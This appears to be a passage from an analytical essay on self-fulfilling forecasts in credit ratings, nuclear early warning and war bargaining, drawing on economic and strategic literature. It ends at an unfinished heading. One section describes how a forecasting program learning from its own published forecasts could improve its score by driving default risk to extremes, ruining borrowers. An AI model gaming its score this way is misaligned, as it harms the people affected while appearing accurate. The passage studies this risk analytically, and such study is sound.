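Ferri and colleagues argue that the rating agencies worsened the East Asian financial crisis of 1997. They used data on 17 countries to estimate the rating that each country's economic figures justified. Before the crisis, Korea's actual rating was about two notches above the estimate, and Thailand's was one or two above. By the end of 1997, Moody's had cut Korea by six notches and Thailand by five, to just below investment grade. The estimates never put either country that low. Ratings were therefore procyclical, meaning that they reinforced the existing trend. Ferri and colleagues suspect that the agencies, having failed to predict the crisis, became harsh to repair their reputations.

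The evidence that ratings overshot is stronger than the evidence that they deepened the crisis. Even the overshooting is uncertain, because the statistical model explains only about a third of the variation in ratings, and the agencies may have known things the model left out. In 1998 the model's estimates fell toward the actual ratings. This could mean the downgrades had damaged the economies, or that the agencies had noticed the damage first. Ferri and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

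Other researchers doubt that the downgrades did much harm. Mora (2001), as summarized by Kaminsky and Schmukler, agreed that ratings were procyclical but questioned whether they had made borrowing more expensive. *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises* notes that in most countries the downgrades came just before the crisis ended, and that some came during the recovery. Downgrades that late can't have done much to speed up the crisis.

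Ratings often change late because agencies try to look past the business cycle and avoid changes they may soon have to reverse. In *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability*, Altman and Rijken (2004) found that agencies wait until a rating is well out of line with the borrower's finances, and then correct only part of the difference. Manso cites another study that found agencies reluctant to downgrade borrowers with rating triggers.

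In the default-risk loop, smoothing the rating can reduce how much a temporary shock raises risk in the next period. Suppose that *c* is 0.5, the rating is 8 percent, and the underlying risk doubles from 4 to 8 percent for one period only. An agency that publishes the latest risk raises its rating to 12 percent. The real risk is then 10 percent in the next period, even though the underlying risk has returned to 4 percent. An agency that moves its rating only a quarter of the way toward the latest risk raises it to 9 percent, and the real risk in the next period is 8.5 percent.

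If the underlying risk stays at 8 percent, both agencies eventually reach 16 percent, but the slower one needs about five times as many revisions to get halfway there. Smoothing therefore protects borrowers from brief scares but not from lasting problems. Waiting is also risky, because a late downgrade of several notches can set off many triggers at once.

### Ratings that hold investors together

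A rating can also prevent a crisis that investors' fears would otherwise cause. In Boot and Milbourn's model, a company can invest borrowed money in a safe project or a gamble, and lenders can't see which it chooses. Suppose it borrows $100. The safe project pays $143 for certain, while the gamble has an 80 percent chance of paying $150 and otherwise pays nothing. Lenders ask for $100 back if they expect the safe project, but $125 if they expect the gamble, because they will then get nothing one time in five.

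| What lenders expect | Repayment | Owners' average profit from the safe project | Owners' average profit from the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $100 | $43 | $40 |
| Gamble | $125 | $18 | $20 |

The owners do best by choosing whatever the lenders expect, so either expectation comes true. Now suppose some lenders, such as pension funds, always follow the rating and ask for only $100 if it is good. If they provide more than 40 percent of the money, the total repayment falls below $115. The owners then prefer the safe project even if the other lenders expect a gamble. The others can work this out, so they ask for $100 too.

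The same rigid rules can therefore steady a borrower while its rating is good and force investors to sell after a downgrade. In the published version of the paper, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) also emphasize the credit watch, in which an agency announces that it is reviewing a rating. The borrower can use the review to promise changes that would preserve its rating, which gives it a chance to prove a bad forecast wrong before the agency publishes it.

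### Why people give a public forecast too much weight

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that even sensible people can overreact to a public forecast. In the paper's model, everyone wants both to be right and to act as others do. Each person has a private estimate and sees the same public forecast. Let *p* be the precision of the public forecast (1 divided by the variance of its error), *q* the precision of each private estimate, and *w* the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1.

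Someone who cares only about being right gives the public forecast a weight of *p*/(*p* + *q*). But everyone else has seen the public forecast too, so it is also a good clue to what they will do. People who want to match others therefore give it more weight, and since everyone knows this, the weight rises further. It settles at

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-w)\,q}.$$

If the public and private information are equally precise, the public forecast gets a weight of 50 percent when *w* is 0, 67 percent when *w* is 0.5, and 80 percent when *w* is 0.75. An error in the public forecast moves everyone in the same direction, while private errors mostly cancel out across the group.

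A public forecast can therefore make people less accurate. Suppose *w* is 0.75 and the private estimates have a precision of 1. Without a public forecast, people's average squared error is 1. A public forecast with a precision of one eighth raises it to 1.33. With a precision of one half, the error returns to 1, and with a precision of 1 it falls to 0.68.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, used the same model to argue that such harm is unlikely in practice. Making a public forecast more precise can do harm only if the forecast is less than one eighth as precise as private estimates. Central banks, whose forecasts were at the center of the debate, devote far more resources to forecasting than any private firm.

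Morris, Shin and Tong accepted this but showed that the problem can return if public and private information contain the same error. In one case from their example, a central bank halves the error variance of its forecast by adding a source, but people's average squared error rises from 0.35 to 0.39 because the new source contains a mistake that also affects their private estimates. If that mistake is half as large, the average squared error falls to 0.20 instead. Svensson considers this second case more sensible.

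### When repeated retraining settles down

Developers of machine-learning models face the rating agency's problem whenever people react to a model's predictions. Those reactions change the data, so the developers retrain the model, and people then react to the new predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the conditions under which this process settles.

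Their condition depends on three quantities. *ε* is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit, *β* limits how strongly a shift in the data can change the direction in which training pushes the settings, and *γ* is how sharply the training penalty curves upward around the best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from a stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is below 1, retraining settles on one stable model, which is the best fit to the data that the model itself produces. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In the credit example with an ordinary squared-error penalty, *β* and *γ* are equal and *ε* is *c*, so the condition is again that *c* is below 1.

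A stable model doesn't necessarily get the best score. Suppose *c* is 0.9 and a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. The accurate forecast of 40 percent has an average penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 0 percent, the real risk is 4 percent and the average penalty is 0.04. If it publishes 100 percent, the real risk is 94 percent and the average penalty is 0.06. Both extreme forecasts score better than the accurate one because they make the outcome easier to predict.

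Ordinary retraining doesn't exploit this, since it treats the data as given. A program that learns from the results of its own published forecasts might exploit it. If the program changed its forecast in small steps to improve its score, a forecast that started at 40 percent would move toward 0, while one that started anywhere above about 51 percent would move toward 100. The program's score would improve both when it saved borrowers and when it ruined them.

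### What changes when AI writes the forecast

Rating agencies change their ratings occasionally, but an AI model could revise its estimate of a company's default risk every hour. At *c* = 0.9, the rating goes from 4 to 27 percent in ten revisions. These would take two and a half years if the agency revised the rating quarterly, but ten hours if a model revised it hourly, which is too little time for a company in AIG's position to sell $40 billion of assets.

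Frequent updates could also make ratings less dangerous if contracts required slightly more collateral after each small rise in estimated risk, instead of a large amount all at once after a downgrade. AIG would then have had to post more collateral in 2007, when it still had time to raise money or stop taking risks. Frequent updates would be most dangerous if contracts kept the single large demand, because even a brief error in a rating could then set off a demand for billions.

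If many investors use the same AI model, its answers can work like a public forecast even if nobody publishes them. Each investor asks in private, but can guess that others have asked the same question and received much the same answer. The model has probably also learned from the news that shaped the investors' own estimates. Morris and colleagues found that a more precise forecast can do harm in this situation.

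More competition between providers would not necessarily help. In Manso's model with two agencies, contracts based on the lower rating lead to the tough solution, and those based on the higher rating lead to the soft one. He cites a check of 50 bank loan contracts in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. If lenders act on the most alarming of several AI forecasts, adding another provider makes an alarming forecast more likely.

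An AI forecast can also reach investors without going through a regulated rating agency. The borrower may then have no credit watch period in which to respond, and nobody to negotiate with. A provider that sells to investors avoids the conflict of interest that comes from charging borrowers, but it has less reason to care whether a borrower survives.

Providers could at least measure their own influence by delaying publication for a random selection of borrowers and comparing those borrowers' borrowing costs and defaults with those of the others. The difference would give an estimate of *c*. A good track record doesn't rule out such influence, since a forecast that causes defaults can be perfectly accurate. Market prices don't settle the matter either, because they may already reflect the forecast. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank that shapes market beliefs may see "merely its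 own reflection" in the economy.

In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter and briefly pushed the S&P 500 share index down by about 0.3 percent. The index recovered within minutes, once officials had denied the report. Anyone near the building could see that nothing had exploded, but a forecast that a bank will fail next month is much harder to refute. If enough depositors withdraw their money in response, the bank may fail for that reason, and nobody may find out that the forecast was wrong.

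## Warning time and the incentive to strike first

A forecast of military attack can also be self-fulfilling. A government that expects a rival to strike may strike first to limit the damage, even if the rival had no such plan. Schelling illustrated the problem with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

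### How likely an attack must be before striking first pays

Take two nuclear-armed rivals, each of which values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 0 | −100 |
| Government attacks | −60 | −80 |

Both rivals want peace. But if war is coming anyway, each does better to attack than to wait, because an attack destroys some of the other's weapons before the other can use them. Like the redemption game among a fund's investors, this game has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both attack.

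Let *q* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. Its average payoff is −100*q* if it waits and −60(1 − *q*) − 80*q*, or −60 − 20*q*, if it attacks. Attacking is better than waiting when *q* is above 75 percent.

In Schelling's version of this rule, attacking a rival that would have waited leaves a country 60 points worse off than peace. Waiting for a rival that does attack leaves it 20 points worse off than attacking at the same time. Attacking is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the rival will attack is above 60/(60 + 20), or 75 percent. If more accurate missiles reduce the first loss from 60 to 20, this threshold falls to 50 percent.

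A government can then start a war because it expects the other side to attack out of fear. Suppose both governments know there is a 60 percent chance that B will attack whatever A does, by accident or because its leaders want war, and only a 10 percent chance that A will attack whatever B does. Neither has a reason to strike first if the threshold is 75 percent, but A does if it is 50 percent. B can work this out, so it attacks too, although the 10 percent chance alone would not have given it a reason to. Nobody puts the danger at 60 percent on an ordinary day, so these thresholds matter mainly in a crisis or after an alarm.

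Schelling concluded that a government can gain by making its rival harder to surprise. He compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In the same way, a rich country might pay for improvements to its rival's warning system, because a rival that can't be surprised has less to fear.

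### Forces that survive a first strike

The main objection to this model is that the large nuclear powers have second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could hit back, such as missiles on submarines. Striking first therefore gains very little. Suppose a country loses 95 if it strikes first, 98 if both sides attack at the same time, and 100 if it is struck first. A needless attack would add 95 to its losses, while waiting too long would add only 2 compared with attacking, so the threshold rises to 98 percent.

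Secure forces also discourage attacks made for gain instead of out of fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which contrasts the nuclear standoff with a race to build advanced AI, gives the value that victory must have before an attack is worthwhile:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. If *D* is 100 and *I* is negligible, victory has to be worth about 11 to justify attacking when *π* is 90 percent, but 900 when *π* is 10 percent.

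Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, found a class of games in which war never breaks out even though striking first is an advantage, and concluded that theorists had focused too narrowly on that advantage. *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of his book on deterrence (Powell, 2009), extends the analysis to *M* nuclear powers. In that analysis, a crisis is completely stable if each power would strike first only when it thought the chance of war was above (*M* − 1)/*M*.

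A simple argument leads to the same number. Suppose that two powers would each strike only if the other had more than a 75 percent chance of striking first. Only one can be first, so the two chances add up to at most 100 percent and can't both be above 75. At least one power therefore has no reason to strike, and once the other realizes this, it has no reason either. The argument requires a threshold above 67 percent for three powers and above 75 percent for four. The 75 percent in the example is therefore high enough for three powers but not for four, and the 50 percent is too low even for two. When the threshold is too low, the argument no longer rules out war, but war isn't inevitable.

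The objection's weak point is that it assumes the powers' estimates are accurate. Two governments that have both received false alarms can each be 80 percent sure that the other is about to strike. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises differ both in how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and in how far leaders can control escalation. Secure forces weaken those incentives but don't by themselves give leaders that control. The objection also doesn't apply if retaliation is impossible, as in a wargame scenario from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) where LLMs are told that whoever strikes first will probably survive and dominate.

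### What an alarm means

Suppose a warning system checks for an attack at regular intervals, and the chance that one is under way at any given check is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the checks when there is none. Out of a million checks, 100 coincide with an attack, and the system detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 produce about 1,000 false alarms. Therefore, 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, are for real attacks. The table shows how this percentage changes if engineers reduce the false-alarm rate.

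| False-alarm rate | Real alarms per million checks | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

A better system gives fewer false alarms, but each one is more convincing. A government with a threshold of 75 percent would ignore an alarm from either of the first two systems unless it had other evidence, so their false alarms would not start a war on their own. It would act on every alarm from the third system, and so launch ten needless attacks per million checks.

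The danger of a mistaken attack is therefore greatest when the warning system is just reliable enough to act on. At that point, the rate jumps from zero to about 33 needless attacks per million checks, then falls as the system improves further. If secure forces raise the threshold to 98 percent, the peak is only about 2 per million. Combining secure forces with accurate warning therefore keeps the risk low, and the most endangered government is a vulnerable one with a fairly good warning system.

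Poor warning also does harm. A government that ignores every alarm will ignore the real ones too, and frequent false alarms may repeatedly put forces on alert even if nobody fires. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats the design of a warning system as a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and counts a correct warning that comes too late as a miss.

Officials can shift this trade-off by requiring more or less evidence before they act. In Schelling's model, a government that feels in greater danger usually accepts weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival is then in greater danger and tends to do the same. Both end up accepting weaker evidence than they would if they could make a binding agreement.

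Schelling found that two equally dangerous rivals might do best with no warning systems. In the payoffs above, surprise lowers the victim's payoff by 20 and raises the attacker's by 20, so a warning does not improve their combined payoff, while a false alarm can start a war. This result assumes the chance of a deliberate attack is fixed. If good warning deters attackers, as most governments believe, getting rid of it could make deliberate attacks more likely.

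He also saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count radars but can't see how much evidence officials will demand in a future emergency. AI doesn't solve this problem, since a program's alarm threshold is just as hard for a rival to observe, and the operators can change it in seconds.

### What spare minutes and doubt were worth

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint air defense command of the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet missile attack because simulated data had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on alert. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected an attack.

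On June 3, 1980, the screens again showed incoming missiles. This time the numbers kept changing, and screens at different command posts did not match. Bomber crews started their engines before officers dismissed the alarm, but it recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a faulty 46-cent computer chip.

In the model, a second source can remove most of the doubt about an alarm. Suppose a satellite alarm means attack 9 percent of the time, and a radar can check it a few minutes later. The radar has the same error rates as the satellite, but its errors are unrelated to the satellite's. If the radar also detects missiles, the chance of attack rises to 99 percent. If it detects none, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. A government that has to decide before the radar result arrives has only the 9 percent estimate to act on.

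The second source is worth this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the same AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data, and confirms half of the satellite's false alarms. A second alarm then raises the chance of attack from 9 percent to only 16 percent. An official who thinks the two sources are independent will believe the chance is 99 percent. A rival's explanation over a hotline could provide separate evidence, though the rival might be lying.

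In the best-known Soviet case, an officer's doubt mattered more than a second sensor. On September 26, 1983, the Oko satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a few missiles. As Horowitz (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not trust the new system.

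Petrov relied on knowledge of what a sensible attacker would do, which the satellites could not supply. Suppose an alarm alone makes an attack 50 percent likely, only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would show so few. Taking the number of missiles into account then lowers the chance of attack to about 4 percent.

Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is hard to know, because Petrov's job was to report and his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua notes that the warning did not automatically lead to a decision to retaliate. Phua also cites the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, when Russian leaders had to judge whether a launch they had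 detected was a threat. The rocket carried scientific instruments, but it was real, so more accurate detection would not have answered their question.

Some false alarms did not involve missile sensors. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) retells a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which a bear at the perimeter of a base in Minnesota set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer recognized the error before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

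People caught the mistake in time in all of these cases. The cases show that delay and doubt can prevent disaster, but they don't show how often people would catch such mistakes, because nobody would be left to study the worst failures.

### Does AI give leaders less time or more?

In their introduction to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on new military technologies, Trinkunas and Lin describe the contributors as "collectively pessimistic" about the short to medium term. Many of these technologies speed up events and flood decision-makers with data, and people under time pressure rely more on mental shortcuts. An AI system for nuclear crises would also have very few real cases to learn from, so developers would have to train it partly on simulations and wargames. It might not be able to explain its conclusions, and adversaries would have a strong incentive to feed it false data.

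In a 2026 commentary, the Irregular Warfare Center goes further and argues that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems designed to shorten the time between detection and decision, and that they are removing the margin for human judgment that mattered in Petrov's case.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes ways AI could prevent false alarms. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or recognize a faulty sensor from unusual readings. Such a program might have helped in 1980, when the fault was in the equipment. It would have been less useful in 1995, and Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge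 whether a launch is a threat.

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If the staff need 10 minutes to confirm a launch and 5 to pass on an order, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in 2 minutes would give the leader 23. If the rival then deploys missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, the leader has no time to decide without the software and 8 minutes with it. In this example, the software helps, as the optimists say, but the pessimists are still right that leaders have less time than they used to.

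The leader benefits from the saved time only if the armed forces don't use it for something else. According to Horowitz, conventional wars fought partly by AI could move so fast that governments fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision. They might then adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing before incoming missiles land, or allow field commanders to use nuclear weapons without further orders. But he also points out that militaries want control over their most destructive weapons and test them strictly. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

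That commitment guarantees that a person decides, but the person may have no evidence besides the alarm. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might trust an AI system too much to doubt it, or that there might be no watch officer at all.

### Can AI find hidden missiles?

AI could threaten peace even without a role in early warning if it helped one side find the other's second-strike forces. Horowitz describes drones that follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages that detect passing submarines. If one side could find the other's forces, the threshold in the example would fall from 98 percent back toward 75 or 50.

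He gives several reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Underwater sensors have limited power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines would take a great many of them. On land, a launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a weapon arrives. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to process the images, and a missile takes another 30 to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometers. If AI cuts the processing to one minute, the area shrinks to about 1,300, but further gains in analysis would hardly help because the missile's flight takes up nearly all of the remaining time.

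An attacker also has to destroy almost all of a country's launchers at once. If each launcher has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 54 percent for 12 launchers but only 0.6 percent for 100. This is less reassuring if the outcomes are correlated. An AI model that has learned to recognize one feature shared by all the launchers may find every one of them, or none if the defender has learned to hide that feature.

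A government with 12 launchers may put its missiles on higher alert merely because it fears that a rival's AI can find them, even if the technology doesn't work. It can't safely assume that the AI is overrated.

Horowitz therefore expects the effect of AI to depend mainly on how confident governments are in their second-strike forces. Confident governments have little to gain from automating risky steps, but he thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. He also expects the danger to change over time, as people's trust in a technology changes. They may trust it too much when it is new, then too little after some accidents, and so miss benefits such as early detection of a false warning. He expects their trust to match the technology's quality more closely as they gain experience. This fits the false-alarm model, in which the most dangerous time is when people first find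 a warning system convincing enough to act on. But Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to test these predictions.

Automation can make second-strike forces more secure. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to detect a nuclear attack, ask the General Staff for a response and, if none came, pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Leaders who know that their forces will retaliate even if they themselves are dead have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss a related advantage in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, that automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. But if such a system mistakes something else for an attack, fewer people can stop a launch.

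So far the largest changes are outside nuclear forces. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack continues. The paper also reports modest progress on human control, such as China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. These findings make the Irregular Warfare Center's claim about all nine nuclear powers look too sweeping, at least for the United States. But Agahi reports that the Pentagon also plans to use AI to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify missile threats, which could introduce the same errors into several sources of warning.

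### When precautions become evidence

Phua's commentary describes a danger that remains even if AI systems are accurate and people stay in charge. Detecting a military movement is quicker than understanding it. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could see the ships and aircraft but not tell whether they were a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war. A government in this position often takes precautions before it knows its rival's intent, because a higher alert level seems safer than doing nothing. The rival may then see the alert as preparation for an attack.

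A rival that sees such an alert might raise its estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Its warning system still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but the probability that an alarm means a real attack is now 91 percent instead of 9 percent. Officers who would have dismissed a false alarm from a faulty chip the week before could now fire in response to it.

Phua suggests that before acting on an AI warning, officials should ask whether others will see the response and whether they can reverse it. Moving bombers affects the rival, but checking a second satellite does not. If faster analysis gives a government ten more minutes and it uses them for such checks, the rival has no new reason to be afraid.

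## Forecasts in diplomacy: whether better prediction makes agreement easier

Governments usually negotiate before they fight over territory, trade or influence. War kills people and destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why sensible governments sometimes fail to find such a deal. His main answers are that they have secrets and reasons to lie about them, and that they can't trust each other's promises. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that they can't divide what they are fighting over.

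### Why some deal usually beats war

Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100 to each. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If both governments put A's chance of winning at 60 percent, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

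Now suppose that A's analysts put A's chance of winning at 75 percent and B's analysts put it at 45. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from war, so it demands at least 65. B expects 55 − 10 = 45, so it will concede at most 55. No deal satisfies both, but one would if they agreed on the odds.

More generally, let *V* be the value of the prize, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the two sides' estimates of A's chance of winning, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ their costs. A demands at least $p_A V - c_A$, and B concedes at most $p_B V + c_B$. No deal exists if A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, which means that

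$$(p_A - p_B)\,V > c_A + c_B.$$

In the example, the governments can disagree by up to 20 percentage points and still find a deal, but their analysts are 30 points apart. Disagreement narrows the range of deals both sides would accept only when they are too optimistic about their chances. If each side expects to lose, the range gets wider.

The formula treats each country as a single decision-maker who bears the full cost of war. If leaders on both sides bear only a tenth of their country's cost, a disagreement of just over 2 points is enough to rule out a deal. Fearon leaves such leaders out of his analysis, though he considers them very important in practice.

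He thinks that indivisible prizes are rarely the real obstacle to agreement, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne. Two princes could in principle have taken turns, but domestic politics would have made that unworkable. Software that searches for trades across many issues might find more deals, but it would not remove domestic political obstacles of this kind.

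### When both sides believe the same forecast

Governments can disagree about a war because they know different things, or because the war is so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. AI analysis could reduce the second kind of disagreement. If that kind accounts for 15 of the 30 points of disagreement in the example, removing it leaves 15 and creates a bargaining range of 5 points.

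Shared errors, which make markets more volatile, can make agreement easier. Suppose governments A and B each make an estimate with a typical error of 15 points, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent, A's estimate will be more than 20 points above B's in about 17 percent of disputes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, as Begin and colleagues found for copies of one small model, this will happen in about 4 percent. Halving the errors but keeping them independent would reduce it to about 3 percent. Sharing a mediocre model can therefore help keep the peace nearly as much as using two much better models with independent errors.

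The two sides can reach a settlement even if they share a forecast that is badly wrong. If A's true odds of winning are 60 percent but both sides believe they are 80 percent, they will settle on a share of between 70 and 90 percent for A. They avoid war, but B gives up more than it had to and may reopen the dispute if it discovers the mistake.

All of this requires governments to believe the same forecast, and they may not. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay based on a ten-week research project, suggests they might run separate national services and hold on to conflicting evidence. Even a single model may give the two sides different answers. Rival ministries will often ask their questions in different languages, and *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, a study cited in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), examines how that can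 change the answers.

### Secrets, bluffs and mediators

Better information on one side can widen a disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. As Fearon recounts, Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. If "almost certainly" means 95 percent, the two governments' estimates were 45 points apart, and a deal was possible only if the war's combined costs to both sides came to at least 45 percent of the stakes. If Japan had also thought a Russian victory almost certain, it would have had more reason to accept Russia's terms.

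Japan couldn't explain this to the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe it and the details might have given away Japan's plan of attack. A government that publishes an AI forecast of its own victory faces the same problem. It would want its rival to believe the forecast even if it were false, so the rival learns little from it. In Fearon's model, announcements that involve no sacrifice or risk don't change the other side's demands.

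In July 1914, German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. For its warnings to be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, and this can bring war closer.

A neutral mediator with good software could take in both governments' secrets and publish only each side's odds of winning a war. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economists' models, explains when this kind of mediation can work. If both sides know the odds but not each other's costs of fighting, the mediator can propose dividing what is in dispute in proportion to military strength, such as 60 to 40. Each side prefers this to war, however small its costs, and where neither gains by striking first, no outsider has to enforce the agreement.

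If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong government won't settle without a large share of what is in dispute, and a weak one will pretend to be strong to get as much. The only way to discourage bluffing is to attach some risk of war to the larger share. A mediator's AI would have the same difficulty if it relied on what governments told it, so it would need evidence it could check, such as satellite images of bases.

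Some evidence suggests that this kind of transparency helps. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites research by Early and Gartzke, who found that countries with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be involved in military disputes with many deaths. Such countries also tend to be rich and well armed, so the satellites may not be the reason. According to the essay, AI forecasts are unlikely to reduce secrecy much, because governments can respond by making themselves harder to predict, for instance by hiding weapons programs.

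### How a fairly good forecast can create a risk of war

Governments can also fight when they agree on who would win, if one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 to each, both put A's chance of winning a war at 60 percent, and A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight. A would lose 10 from the fighting itself. B would lose 10 if it is firm and 30 if it is soft, but A doesn't know which it is. A firm B will concede up to 70 and a soft B up to 90, so A can safely demand 70. If A demands 90, a soft B will accept, but a firm B will fight, and war is worth only 50 to A. A does better on average by demanding 90 if B is more likely to be soft than firm.

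A then buys an AI forecast of B's type. The table shows the resulting risk of war for different shares of firm rivals.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Risk of war if 60% of rivals are firm | Risk of war if 40% of rivals are firm |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 40% |
| 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If most rivals are firm, A makes the safe demand when it has no forecast. With a forecast that is right 75 percent of the time, A demands 90 whenever the forecast is "soft". A quarter of the firm rivals are mislabeled as soft, and they fight. If most rivals are soft, A demands 90 even without a forecast, and the same forecast prevents three quarters of the wars that would result.

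So whether a forecast stabilizes this negotiation depends on what A would have done without it. As with missile warnings, a cautious government is in the most danger when forecasts first become accurate enough to act on. In this example, that happens at 60 percent accuracy, where the risk jumps from zero to about 24 percent.

### Accurate forecasts of decline

A perfectly accurate forecast can also lead to war if it shows a government that its position is about to get worse. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would settle who gets both. A has a 30 percent chance of winning this year, but its army is growing and everyone expects its chance to be 80 percent next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 70 percent of 200, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, which is 130. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year B could expect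 only 10 from a war (20 percent of 100, minus 10), so A will offer it only 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110 to B, so it attacks.

Both sides would be better off if A took 30 each year and B took 70. Over the two years, A would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war, and B would get 140 instead of 130. But A can't commit to taking only 30 once it is strong. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

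In this example, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning next year to be above 60 percent. If the true figure is 50 but B's analysts estimate 70, B starts a needless war that better analysts would have prevented. If the true figure is 80 but B's analysts put it below 60, better analysts would cause a war. More accurate prediction therefore makes a government less likely to attack if it has been exaggerating its decline, and more likely to if it has overlooked it.

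AI may itself shift military power, but top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Earlier this summer they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A government that relies on such forecasts may be slow to notice that its position is weakening, which would leave it less time to negotiate.

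AI could make promises easier to check. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* predicts that easier monitoring will favor short agreements that governments can renegotiate as conditions change. Being able to check state A's promises would help state B only if A lost something by breaking them. If B can see more clearly that A's army is growing but can't do anything about it short of war, B has a stronger reason to attack now.

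### How good AI forecasts of world events are

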